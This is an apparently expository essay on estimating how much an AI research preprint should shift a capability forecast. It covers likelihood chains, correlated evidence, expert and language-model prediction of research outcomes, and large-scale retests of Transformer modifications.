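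An unfair comparison can also make a new method look better than it is. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compared optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's numbers during training. On two tasks, no alternative beat AdamW, a widely used optimizer, once the researchers had tuned AdamW with the same care. An earlier paper could honestly report a gain over AdamW that came mostly from tuning AdamW less carefully than the new method.

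The size of the tested models bears on whether a method will scale up. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) retested 11 optimizers and found that the best alternatives to AdamW gave only modest speedups, which fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A speedup of that size is equivalent to about three weeks of growth in frontier compute. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that one family of methods lost its advantage over AdamW in larger models, but AdEMAMix and MARS still beat the rest by a wide margin.

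Whether a gain grows or shrinks across several model sizes is better evidence than one result at the largest size the compute budget allowed. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that training length also matters, because the ranking of methods changes with the amount of training text per parameter. It recommends testing a grid of model sizes and training lengths, and a preprint with one short run of one model covers only one combination in that grid.

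Released code makes it easier to find out whether a result is real and whether it transfers. Rerunning that code on the original data mostly tests whether the result is real. Testing transfer requires trying the method on different data or rewriting it inside another system. Missing code is a weaker warning sign when the authors work for a company that rarely releases any.

Suppose one preprint has unknown authors and no code, and tested only a single small model. A forecaster might estimate its chance of adoption as 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 1.1%, which gives a forecast of 20.2%. A second preprint has code, comes from a frontier developer and reports a steady gain up to 8 billion parameters. Its chance of adoption might be 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 32%, which gives a forecast of 26.4%. The likelihood ratios are 1.01 and 1.43. All eight factors are guesses, but they show why applying the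 same discount to every preprint would be misleading.

### The danger of multiplying guesses

Some forecasters distrust long chains of probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* cites Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

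On this account, Silver's main mistake was not raising the odds of later stages enough to reflect success in earlier ones. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth should be better. The same is true of a method that has just transferred to other laboratories.

Suppose a fifth of new methods are robust and the rest are fragile. Robust methods have a 90% chance of transferring and a 90% chance of scaling up. Fragile ones have a 15% chance of transferring and a 10% chance of scaling up. Over all methods, 30% transfer and 26% scale up, and multiplying these gives a 7.8% chance of both. But most methods that transfer are robust, so 58% of the methods that transfer also scale up. The correct chance of both is therefore 17.4%, more than twice as high.

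Forecasters can also lower their estimate just by adding steps. Someone who splits adoption into noticing the paper, assigning staff, getting computing time and finishing before the deadline, and gives each a cautious 0.7, will get 0.24 instead of 0.5. Arbital also warns that such chains leave out alternative routes. A developer might skip the published method and use a variant that works better, or the paper might lead somebody else to a different solution.

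Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose post on the fallacy is quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), therefore goes too far when he recommends never reasoning this way. A forecaster can keep the chain short and compare its product with the share of equally promising papers that reached frontier systems within a similar time. If one in six did, a product of 6% is much too low.

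### What the trend already includes

A forecaster's starting number usually already reflects research. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* uses trend extrapolation as the baseline for forecasts, and Robin Hanson argues in *AI Architecture* that past track records are the best basis for estimating future progress. The benchmark scores behind such a trend come from systems whose developers were already reading papers and adopting useful methods from them. If developers keep doing so at the same rate, the trend continues.

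Suppose a hundred preprints as promising as the one in the example appear every year. If each has a 6% chance of being adopted, developers will adopt about six, as they did in previous years. A forecaster who starts from the trend and then multiplies the odds by 1.08 for each preprint will finish the year above 99%, although nothing unusual has happened.

The 1.2-point rise is therefore correct only if the starting 20% left out papers of this kind. A forecast based on a trend already includes the usual flow of research, so it should change only to the extent that this year's research differs from that flow. If the year's preprints add up to seven expected adoptions instead of the usual six, only the one extra adoption should raise the forecast. If they add up to four, the forecast should fall, even though each paper seemed to justify raising it when it came out.

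Double counting is easier to spot in models that have a separate term for research progress, such as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast. As *Biological Anchors* describes, the forecast estimated the computing needed to train a transformative AI system, then adjusted for better algorithms. Raising it for each new algorithm would count the same progress twice. According to *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky objected that unpredictable paradigm shifts are more realistic than gradual progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later judged Cotra's conclusion twenty years too late. That doesn't prove Yudkowsky's point, because underestimating the rate of ordinary progress would also have made the forecast late.

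A trend line is least reliable for predicting rare, large advances, because a few years of data may contain none, or one that accounts for most of the slope. A paper that could be such an advance gives a forecaster reason to depart from the trend, but a reported improvement alone isn't enough reason.

### Ten papers on one idea

Promising ideas attract follow-up papers. If ten preprints test the same method and a forecaster treats them as independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 1.08^10, or about 2.2, which raises the forecast to 35%. If the forecaster treats them as one piece of evidence, the forecast is 21.2%.

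The first answer can't be right. With these numbers, a forecast of 35% would imply a 75% chance that a developer adopts the method in time, which is too high given that none of the papers includes a test of it in a large model. Fourteen papers would raise the forecast above 40%, the probability if adoption were certain.

Counting agreeing reports that share a source as one report usually gives them too little weight. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) compares such evidence to two newspapers that base their stories on the same wire report. Reading both gives more evidence than reading one of them twice, but less than reading two independent reports. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) studies reports that share a source but make some errors of their own, and finds that agreeing reports together deserve more weight than one independent report unless they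 are completely dependent.

If ten laboratories get the gain in their own code, the first two conditions in the chain are nearly certain, and the chance of adoption rises to 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The forecast is then also 25%, with a ratio of 1.33. An eleventh small experiment would add almost nothing. Success in so many places might also make the method more likely to scale, and so much interest might make a developer more likely to try it, but each of these effects needs its own argument.

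Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit tends to be remarkably low. In a simple case, $n$ equally good estimates have errors with the same correlation $\rho$ between each pair. They are equivalent to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

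independent estimates. With ten papers and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 1.8, and no number of further papers can take it past 2. Using 1.8 as a rough exponent on the 1.08 gives a forecast of 22.3%.

People often miss this kind of overlap even when they know exactly where it comes from. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated signals. In one round the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their average, 7.75. One group saw those four numbers. Another saw the 12 and its average with each of the other three (10.5, 11 and 6). The second group could work back to the original signals, but many just averaged the four numbers they saw, which gives 9.88 and puts far too much weight on the 12.

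Most participants either corrected fully for the overlap or hardly at all, and those who ignored it earned less. The mistake nearly disappeared when there were fewer messages. It was also rare when participants saw both versions of the task, which drew their attention to the shared signal. A forecaster can do something similar by listing what ten papers have in common, such as an author, a dataset or a piece of code, before deciding how much weight to give them together.

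*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates two losses that occur when two sources of information overlap. The second source adds less new information, and a person who doesn't notice the overlap also gives that source too much weight. Correcting the weights removes only the loss from overweighting.

Papers on different ideas can overlap in their effects even if their evidence is independent. Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements and got a 7.9-fold saving in computing over an older design, much less than the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying the individual savings. In the running example, ten unrelated methods with a 6% chance each give a 46% chance that a developer adopts at least one. If adopting several helps no more than adopting one, the forecast is 29%, still well short of 35%.

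### When nobody adopts a method

The chance of adoption should also depend on a paper's age. If a method is ten years old and no large system is known to use it, that is some evidence that it doesn't work at scale. The evidence is stronger if many people have tried the method.

In the example, the chance that a method is real, transfers and scales up is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 12%. Suppose a serious attempt to use such a method in a large system succeeds 30% of the time, and an attempt with any other method always fails. After $n$ independent failures,

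$$P(\text{works} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{0.12 \times 0.7^n}{0.12 \times 0.7^n + 0.88}$$

If nobody has made a serious attempt, the probability stays at 12% however old the paper is. One failed attempt lowers it to 8.7%, five lower it to 2.2%, and ten to 0.4%. If five teams followed the same faulty recipe, though, their failures count as little more than one. A team that tried the method only in small models may also have missed a benefit that appears in larger ones, as happened with Canon layers at academic scale.

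*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* applies this reasoning to models that would think in vectors instead of words. It argues that if their training problems had an easy fix, someone would probably have found it in the past 30 years. It still counts recent small-scale papers as some evidence that the problems are solvable.

Outsiders seldom know how many attempts were made, because companies don't have to report failures. They may not hear about successes either. If there were five attempts and outsiders had only a 50% chance of hearing about any success, hearing nothing would lower the probability from 12% to 7.4%, instead of to 2.2%. That 7.4% includes cases where a company already uses the method. In those cases, the benchmark trend may already include the method's benefit, which then shouldn't raise the forecast again.

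Two forecasters who agree about a method can disagree about what its non-adoption means, because each has to guess how many teams tried it. Philosophers have argued over the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Elliott Sober takes it to mean that absence is typically not very much evidence. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, Strevens (2008) replies that absence is typically not objective evidence, a notion he bases on objective likelihoods. Non-adoption fits his description fairly well, because its likelihood depends on each forecaster's own guess. Released code makes that guess easier. If anyone could have tested a method in an afternoon and hundreds of people downloaded it, a lack of good reports after two years counts more against the method than it would if the method took months to rebuild.

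### Papers that deserve a large update

A preprint can matter even if no developer adopts its method, a possibility the chain leaves out. The preprint can show that something forecasters thought impossible can be done, and other people then know that the obstacle isn't fundamental.

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a basic obstacle prevents current AI systems from learning some skill. The capability has a 1% chance of arriving by the forecast date if the obstacle is real and a 30% chance if it isn't, so the forecast is 3.9%. A preprint then shows a small model learning the skill. Allowing for a possible error, the forecaster lowers the probability that the obstacle is real to 20%. The forecast rises to 24.2%, a likelihood ratio of almost 8. If the forecaster had initially thought the obstacle only 50% likely, the same paper would have raised the forecast from 15.5% to 29.2%, a ratio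 of about 2.25. The size of the update depends on how firmly the forecaster believed the obstacle was real and on whether it was the main thing preventing the capability.

Efficiency figures tend to hide advances that first make a capability possible. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown calculated a 44-fold improvement in the training efficiency of image classifiers. They argue that this figure may strongly underestimate algorithmic progress, because making a capability possible at all is worth astronomically more than later savings. Before such an advance, the available methods might have needed more computing power than anyone could ever supply.

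The average preprint can deserve little weight even if a few should change a forecast a lot. Suppose one in a hundred similar-looking preprints would raise a forecast from 20% to 90% and the rest would do nothing. A forecaster who reads one and can't tell which kind it is should move to 20.7%. If a larger experiment later identifies it as the rare kind, the forecast should rise to 90%, but 20.7% was still the right response to the paper alone.

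Past progress in language models seems to have been about as uneven. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency up to 2023. They attributed 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: switching from LSTMs (an older design that processes text one word at a time) to Transformers, and dividing computing better between larger models and more training text.

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers became more valuable with scale. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, Transformers needed about an eighth of the computing that LSTMs did to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that switching to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so that figure could be well off. The growth within their experiments is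 firmer evidence, and forecasters can look for the same pattern in a new preprint.

If the gain grows steadily across several model sizes, a forecaster might raise the scaling factor in the original example from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance of the capability with the method from 40% to 80%. The forecast then rises to 25.8%, an increase almost five times as large as the original one, even though the factors for transfer and adoption haven't changed.

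## Whether experts can tell in advance which ideas will work

A forecaster who can't test a preprint's method could ask an expert how promising it looks, and use the answer to adjust the guessed probability of each step from paper to capability. This helps only if experts can predict which ideas will work. Two studies from 2025 compared experts' judgements of untried ideas with what happened when somebody tried them, and the experts did poorly in both. Studies from 2026 gave newer AI models similar tasks, and some of the models did better.

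### Ideas before and after 100 hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from an earlier study. In that study, experts and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote research proposals about language models, and reviewers scored them. Each researcher named preferred topics and then received a random idea from one of them, without knowing who or what had written it. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas.

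The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper (113 hours for human ideas and 94 for AI ideas). They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
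|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone tried them, the AI ideas scored better than the human ideas on every measure. Their scores then fell significantly more than those of the human ideas and ended up worse on every measure. This shows that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. The study doesn't establish that human ideas turn out better, because the final difference wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted once.

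Reviewers' scores for individual ideas before execution barely predicted the scores after execution. For effectiveness, the correlation between the two was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas, where 1 would be perfect foresight and 0 none. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the more exciting proposals tended to produce slightly less exciting papers. But 24 ideas are too few to measure a correlation well. The 95% interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the reviewers may have had some foresight that the study was too small to detect.

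### What reviewers missed in the proposals

Reviewers often scored the proposals on the assumption that the methods would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the experimental results. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", turned out not to be much better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

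The later reviewers also noticed missing comparisons with stronger methods, high computing requirements and gains that probably wouldn't generalise, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. Other problems appeared only when someone tried to run the experiment. For example, one AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

Six AI proposals included human evaluation, but the researchers replaced it with automatic scoring to save time and money. The plan to use native speakers as judges was a major reason one of these proposals had received a high excitement score. But leaving out all six ideas didn't change the study's conclusions.

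### Picking the better of two ideas

Scores for excitement and novelty are partly a matter of taste, but the task in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) has a definite answer. The predictor reads descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and predicts which did better on most of the benchmarks used to compare them. The pairs and results came from conference papers, with 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing.

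Twenty-five researchers judged 45 of the harder test pairs. Five of them judged each pair, taking about nine minutes per judgement. The trained system in the table is GPT-4.1, further trained on the 6,000 older pairs and given a tool that finds and summarises related papers.

| Predictor | Test pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
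| Trained system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Untrained GPT-4.1 with the same search tool | 1,585 | About 52% |
| Trained system | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Trained system, unpublished projects | 33 | 63.6% |

The experts' majority vote was no better than a coin toss. The 60% figure overstates the experts' accuracy, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic using scores on these same pairs. The experts also disagreed a lot: on average, an expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, while five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. Mathematical complexity often misled the experts too, which is a reason for caution when a preprint looks impressive because of its equations.

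Wen and colleagues' conclusion that the untrained models are no better than random guessing depends on an unusual scoring rule. They asked each model twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and marked it wrong if its answer changed. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, point out that random guesses would score 25% under this rule. A model that chose arbitrarily but picked the same idea both times would score 50%. A score of 52% could therefore include some real ability, partly hidden by inconsistent answers.

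The main risk is that the trained system already had access to the results. At least one idea in each test pair came out after 1 June 2024, GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. The descriptions of the ideas left out results, and human checkers corrected or removed faulty pairs. Wen and colleagues also tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not sway its predictions, and it was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. It had a mild bias towards complex and specialised ideas.

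The strictest safeguard was to test the system on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which no model could have read about. The projects came from the execution study by Si and colleagues, and each pair compared a new idea with a standard method. The system got 21 right (64%), but the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so this could be luck. Its lead over the experts, seven pairs out of 45, is similarly uncertain.

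### Newer models

Mule and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It got 77.1% right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training. But the training and test ideas came from the same years, so this score isn't evidence that the model can predict future research. A version that reasons before answering scored 67.5% on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues. On recent papers from other fields, such as speech synthesis, every trained version scored between 25% and 50%. The version that scored 67.5% often gave poor reasons, such as preferring an idea for being more recent when neither description had a date.

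A model without special training has also done better than a simple rule. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better of two machine-learning solutions in 61.5% of 18,438 comparisons. Always choosing the more complex solution would have been right in 50.8% of them.

By October 2026 the best language models could often tell whether a small change would help or hurt. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five models on 269 ideas for eight machine-learning competition tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction 82% of the time. But half of the ideas came from prompts asking for a plausible change that would make the score worse. That probably made the direction easier to predict than it would be for preprints, where nearly every idea is meant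 to be an improvement.

All five models also underestimated large effects. When an effect was twice the typical spread, Opus 5.5 predicted about 60% of its true size on average. A forecaster using such a model would tend to underrate major advances.

Records of earlier experiments make predictions much more accurate. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rank untried changes to several AI systems. Across five setups, the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when the model could see past results from the same setup. Results from other setups helped less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test.

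Past results can also mislead. A simple method that averages the results of similar past experiments predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve Nanochat, a small language model, because similar changes had mostly helped in other setups. The variant made Nanochat worse, probably because Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon. The forecasting language model had predicted almost exactly this loss from the description alone. Someone reading a preprint should similarly ask whether frontier models already have something that does the same job.

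### Small projects and narrow topics

All this evidence comes from fairly small projects. Si and colleagues used only new prompting techniques (ways of instructing a language model) that one person could test within three months. Wen and colleagues' experts judged pairs from five topics in language processing. The language models in Wang and colleagues' pretraining experiments had fewer than 200 million parameters.

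A frontier company can also improve an idea that fails at first. The researchers who spent 100 hours on each idea weren't allowed to change the method, so an idea that needed a simple fix would have looked like a failure. Experts could therefore predict better in frontier engineering than these studies suggest. They could also predict worse, because very large training runs can fail in ways that don't show up in small projects.

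*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes somewhat closer to real AI development, although each of its eight tasks ran on a single GPU. In the study, 24 experts and 20 models chose a series of experiments, learning from each result before choosing the next. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Frontier researchers often lack a clean score, and hiding the scoring method roughly halved the efficiency of two older models on four of the tasks, though that drop wasn't statistically significant.

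People can choose experiments well without knowing how they will turn out. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best models closed only about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. The strongest human experts measured this variation in their first experiment, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. A reader can apply the same test to a preprint if it includes repeated runs.

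### How much an expert's enthusiasm should count

Suppose an expert predicts whether a method will transfer with 60% accuracy, for good and bad methods alike. The expert's approval then has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. In the earlier example, a preprint raised a forecast from 20% to 21.2%. The expert's approval would raise the chance of transfer from 30% to 39%, and the forecast to 21.6%. Approval from an expert with 77% accuracy, the same as the trained system's on published pairs, would raise the forecast to only 22.4%.

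Both figures are probably generous, since the studies measured who could predict a paper's results, not whether those results would transfer. I would give general enthusiasm very little weight. An expert's reasons can be worth more, because a reader can check them. If an expert says that a paper leaves out the strongest competing method, the reader can look at the paper's comparisons and, if the omission is real, lower their estimate of the probability that the gain is real.

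It may also help to ask experts how predictable they think the outcome is. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to predict the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Their accuracy was about 20% overall, but it ranged from about 5% on the outcomes they considered hardest to predict without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered easiest. If AI researchers know their limits equally well, a confident judgement from someone who usually says "I can't tell" deserves much more weight than a favourable comment from someone who likes most papers.

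Researchers at frontier companies may be better than the experts in these studies at predicting which ideas will work, because they can see unpublished experiments. This is plausible given how much models benefited from past results. A forecaster would still have to allow for these researchers' interest in their company's success.

### Could trained predictors supply the starting probabilities?

A system that picks the better of two ideas doesn't give the probability that either will work. If only one method in ten transfers, the one it picks will probably fail. Even if a predictor were 77% accurate at predicting transfer itself, a positive prediction would raise a method's chance of transferring from 10% to only 27%. A forecaster would still need to know how often methods of that kind succeed.

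The systems have also mostly learned to predict results that a preprint usually already reports. They could help with a method that has been described but not implemented, but for most preprints the open question is whether the gain will transfer and scale up. A system that predicts this would need training on independent retests and attempts at scaling up, including failed ones. Forecasters would also have to check its probabilities against later outcomes. In *SciPredict*, the models' accuracy was about 20% regardless of their stated confidence.

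For now, such systems are more useful for choosing which preprints to examine closely. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would, on average, yield about 70% of the gain from the best available idea.

When a method is easy to test, running it may be better than asking anyone to predict the result. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that writes and runs the code for AI-generated ideas. The system searched through hundreds of ideas and found a training method that raised a small model's mathematics score from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from a class of Stanford students. On a second task, it cut the training time of a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but human experts had already reached 2.1 minutes.

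## How published methods fare when others test them

The running example used a placeholder of 0.3 for the probability that a method transfers to other people's work. Two research groups have measured something close to this probability. Each group implemented many published methods in one codebase, trained a model with each method, and compared the results with those of an unmodified model. Most of the methods gave no clear benefit. But a leading developer built one of the methods that failed the more recent retest into its largest model, so forecasters also need to know how far to trust the retests.

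### 51 variants in one codebase

By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues tried to find out why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They rewrote the changes in a single codebase and trained a model of about 223 million parameters with each, using the same training settings and keeping either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly constant. They then tested the models on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation.

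The main results cover 51 Transformer variants, 15 of which ended training with a lower loss (prediction error on unseen text) than the original Transformer. Eight of the 15 had more parameters than the original. The other seven represented only three different ideas, because five were versions of the gated linear unit, which multiplies two transformations of the same input together. The success rate was therefore 29%, or 14% if the larger models don't count as successes.

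Narang and colleagues noticed that most of the successful changes were small, made the model bigger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase the team used for its tests. Gains in the last group may not transfer to other codebases, because they may depend on details of the surrounding code.

Bugs could also make good methods look bad. Narang and colleagues therefore asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the new code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which had failed, to see whether tuning would improve it enough. Only two beat its first result, and the better one lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265. The original Transformer had reached 2.182 after the same number of training steps.

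Two of the small changes that helped, RMS normalisation and a gated linear unit called SwiGLU, have since become standard, so a method published today has to beat a baseline that already includes them.

### The Tencent retest

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer methods and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They trained 20 configurations with 1.2 billion parameters each. The paper calls all 20 "modifications", but one is the unmodified baseline, leaving 19 changes. They trained every model on the same 23 billion tokens and used the same settings throughout rather than tuning them for each method. The main score was a model's average accuracy on 12 tests, such as common-sense questions and reading comprehension.

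Two training runs of the same design get slightly different scores, because each starts from different random numbers. To measure this variation, Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times. It scored 48.15%, 48.20% and 48.53%, an average of 48.29% with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. They then expressed each method's score $x$ as a number of standard deviations from the baseline:

$$z = \frac{x - 48.29}{0.21}$$

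Six changes scored above +2 and six below −2. The other seven were too close to the baseline to call.

Some of the six apparent gains could be luck. If 19 useless changes each have a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the change does nothing) by the number of comparisons. The gains from Softpick and HybridNorm remained statistically significant. Softpick alters attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier words in a text, and HybridNorm alters where the model rescales the numbers passing through its layers.

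This calculation may still overstate the evidence, because it treats 0.21 as the exact standard deviation although it comes from only three runs. A t-test that allows for this gives HybridNorm's single run a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction for multiple comparisons. Softpick has better support because Zhao and colleagues trained it three times too. Their t-test gives it a p-value of 0.0053, but multiplying by 19 raises that to 0.10. The paper is inconsistent about whether the repeated runs used the training text in different orders. If they all used the same order, the true variation is probably larger than measured.

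The biggest failures don't depend on such details. Sigmoid Attention, which drops the requirement that attention weights add up to one, scored 16 points lower. Its loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 42% to nearly zero. Readers of a preprint that reported only loss would have had little warning of this.

### Seven gains at 3 billion parameters

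Zhao and colleagues next tried 12 of the changes in a 3-billion-parameter model, again on about 23 billion tokens. The table shows each change's difference from the baseline in percentage points.

| Change | What it alters | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Rescales before attention but after the feed-forward step | +0.67 | Failed to train |
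| QK-Norm | Rescales the vectors that attention compares | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Rescales both before and after each layer | +0.51 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | Uses a simpler feed-forward step | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Reduces the weight of distracting words | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Adds a different gated linear unit to QK-Norm | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | Combines the two | +0.23 | +1.18 |
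| Hyper-connections (reduced version) | Carries information past layers in two streams | −2.03 | Failed to train |
| Attention Residuals | Gives each layer a weighted mix of earlier layers' outputs | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Scales attention scores with the length of the text | −6.21 | Failed to train |
| Sigmoid Attention | Lets attention weights add up to any total | −16.12 | −18.03 |

Training with HybridNorm failed in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Softpick was therefore the only change that both passed the correction and trained successfully at the larger size, which fits the paper's pessimistic title. But all seven of the promising candidates that finished training beat the 3-billion-parameter baseline, including two whose gains at 1.2 billion had been too small to distinguish from luck.

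All seven comparisons used the same baseline run, so they aren't independent successes. If none of the changes had any effect, the baseline would still come last of the eight runs one time in eight, whereas seven independent comparisons would all favor the changes only one time in 128. But an unlucky baseline probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The seven candidates scored within 0.75 points of one another, and the baseline scored more than 0.9 points below the worst of them. That gap is over four standard deviations if runs vary as little at 3 billion parameters as they did at 1.2 billion.

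"Do not transfer" therefore covers both changes that did clear harm and changes that may have had benefits too small for the test to detect. At 1.2 billion parameters, a gain below about 0.4 points couldn't reach the threshold of two standard deviations, so a result in this range is weak evidence either way for a forecaster.

Results from the smaller models also did little to predict which change would help most in the larger ones. Among the seven candidates, QK-Norm with GeGLU rose from seventh to first, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.27, but seven single runs are far too few to show that the true relationship is negative.

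### Why small tests mislead in both directions

A small test is a good guide only if a method saves about the same share of computing at every size. Suppose loss falls as a power of training compute $C$, from $aC^{-\alpha}$ with the old method to $bC^{-\beta}$ with the new one. To match a model trained with the new method, the old method then needs $f$ times as much compute, where

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

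If the two exponents are equal, $f$ is the same at every size. If $\beta$ is 10% larger than $\alpha$, $f$ doubles with every thousandfold increase in compute, so a method that looks useless in a small model can be valuable in a large one. If $\beta$ is 5% smaller, a 1.4-fold advantage disappears over the same increase. Distinguishing these cases requires tests at more than one size.

In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers was the clearest example of a gain that grew with scale. Removing four later improvements from a modern Transformer hardly changed the scaling exponent, so those improvements seem to have saved about the same share of computing at every size tested, though all of the models were very small.

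Another gain that grew with model size came from correcting a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 for dividing compute between larger models and more training text. The rule recommended too little text, partly because they had studied small models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the error made little difference at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested but mattered more as models grew. A forecaster who checked the rule only on small models would have found little wrong with it.

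Other gains shrink, as the speedups from AdamW's rivals did in the 2025 optimizer retests. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between two older optimizers, Adam and SGD, stayed about constant.

A method can also work in shallower models but fail in deeper ones. HybridNorm trained normally with 24 layers but broke down with 28, soon after the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) peaked. Zhao and colleagues attribute the breakdown to a known problem in which the variation in a model's internal numbers grows from layer to layer, but they acknowledge that different settings might have prevented the failure.

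Finally, some methods would help on tasks that small models can't do. The 1.2-billion-parameter baseline scored 27% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. A method that mainly improved difficult reasoning would probably have shown little benefit at that size.

### Attention Residuals and Kimi K3

The most surprising failure in the Tencent retest was Attention Residuals. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer reads, so all earlier outputs count equally. *Attention Residuals* (2026), by Moonshot's Kimi team, replaces the total with a weighted average. The input to layer $l$ is

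$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \frac{\exp(w_l \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp(w_l \cdot k_j)}$$

Here $v_0$ represents the current token, the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers, and $k_i$ is $v_i$ rescaled to a standard size. Each layer has its own learned vector $w_l$, which determines which earlier outputs get the most weight. A version that needs fewer computing resources adds up the outputs within each block of layers, then takes a weighted average of those sums.

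The Kimi team reported a lower loss than the baseline at all five sizes it tested, from 194 million to 528 million active parameters (those the model uses for each token). The block version matched a baseline trained with 1.25 times as much compute. The team then trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This model beat its baseline on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where the score rose from 36.9 to 44.4.

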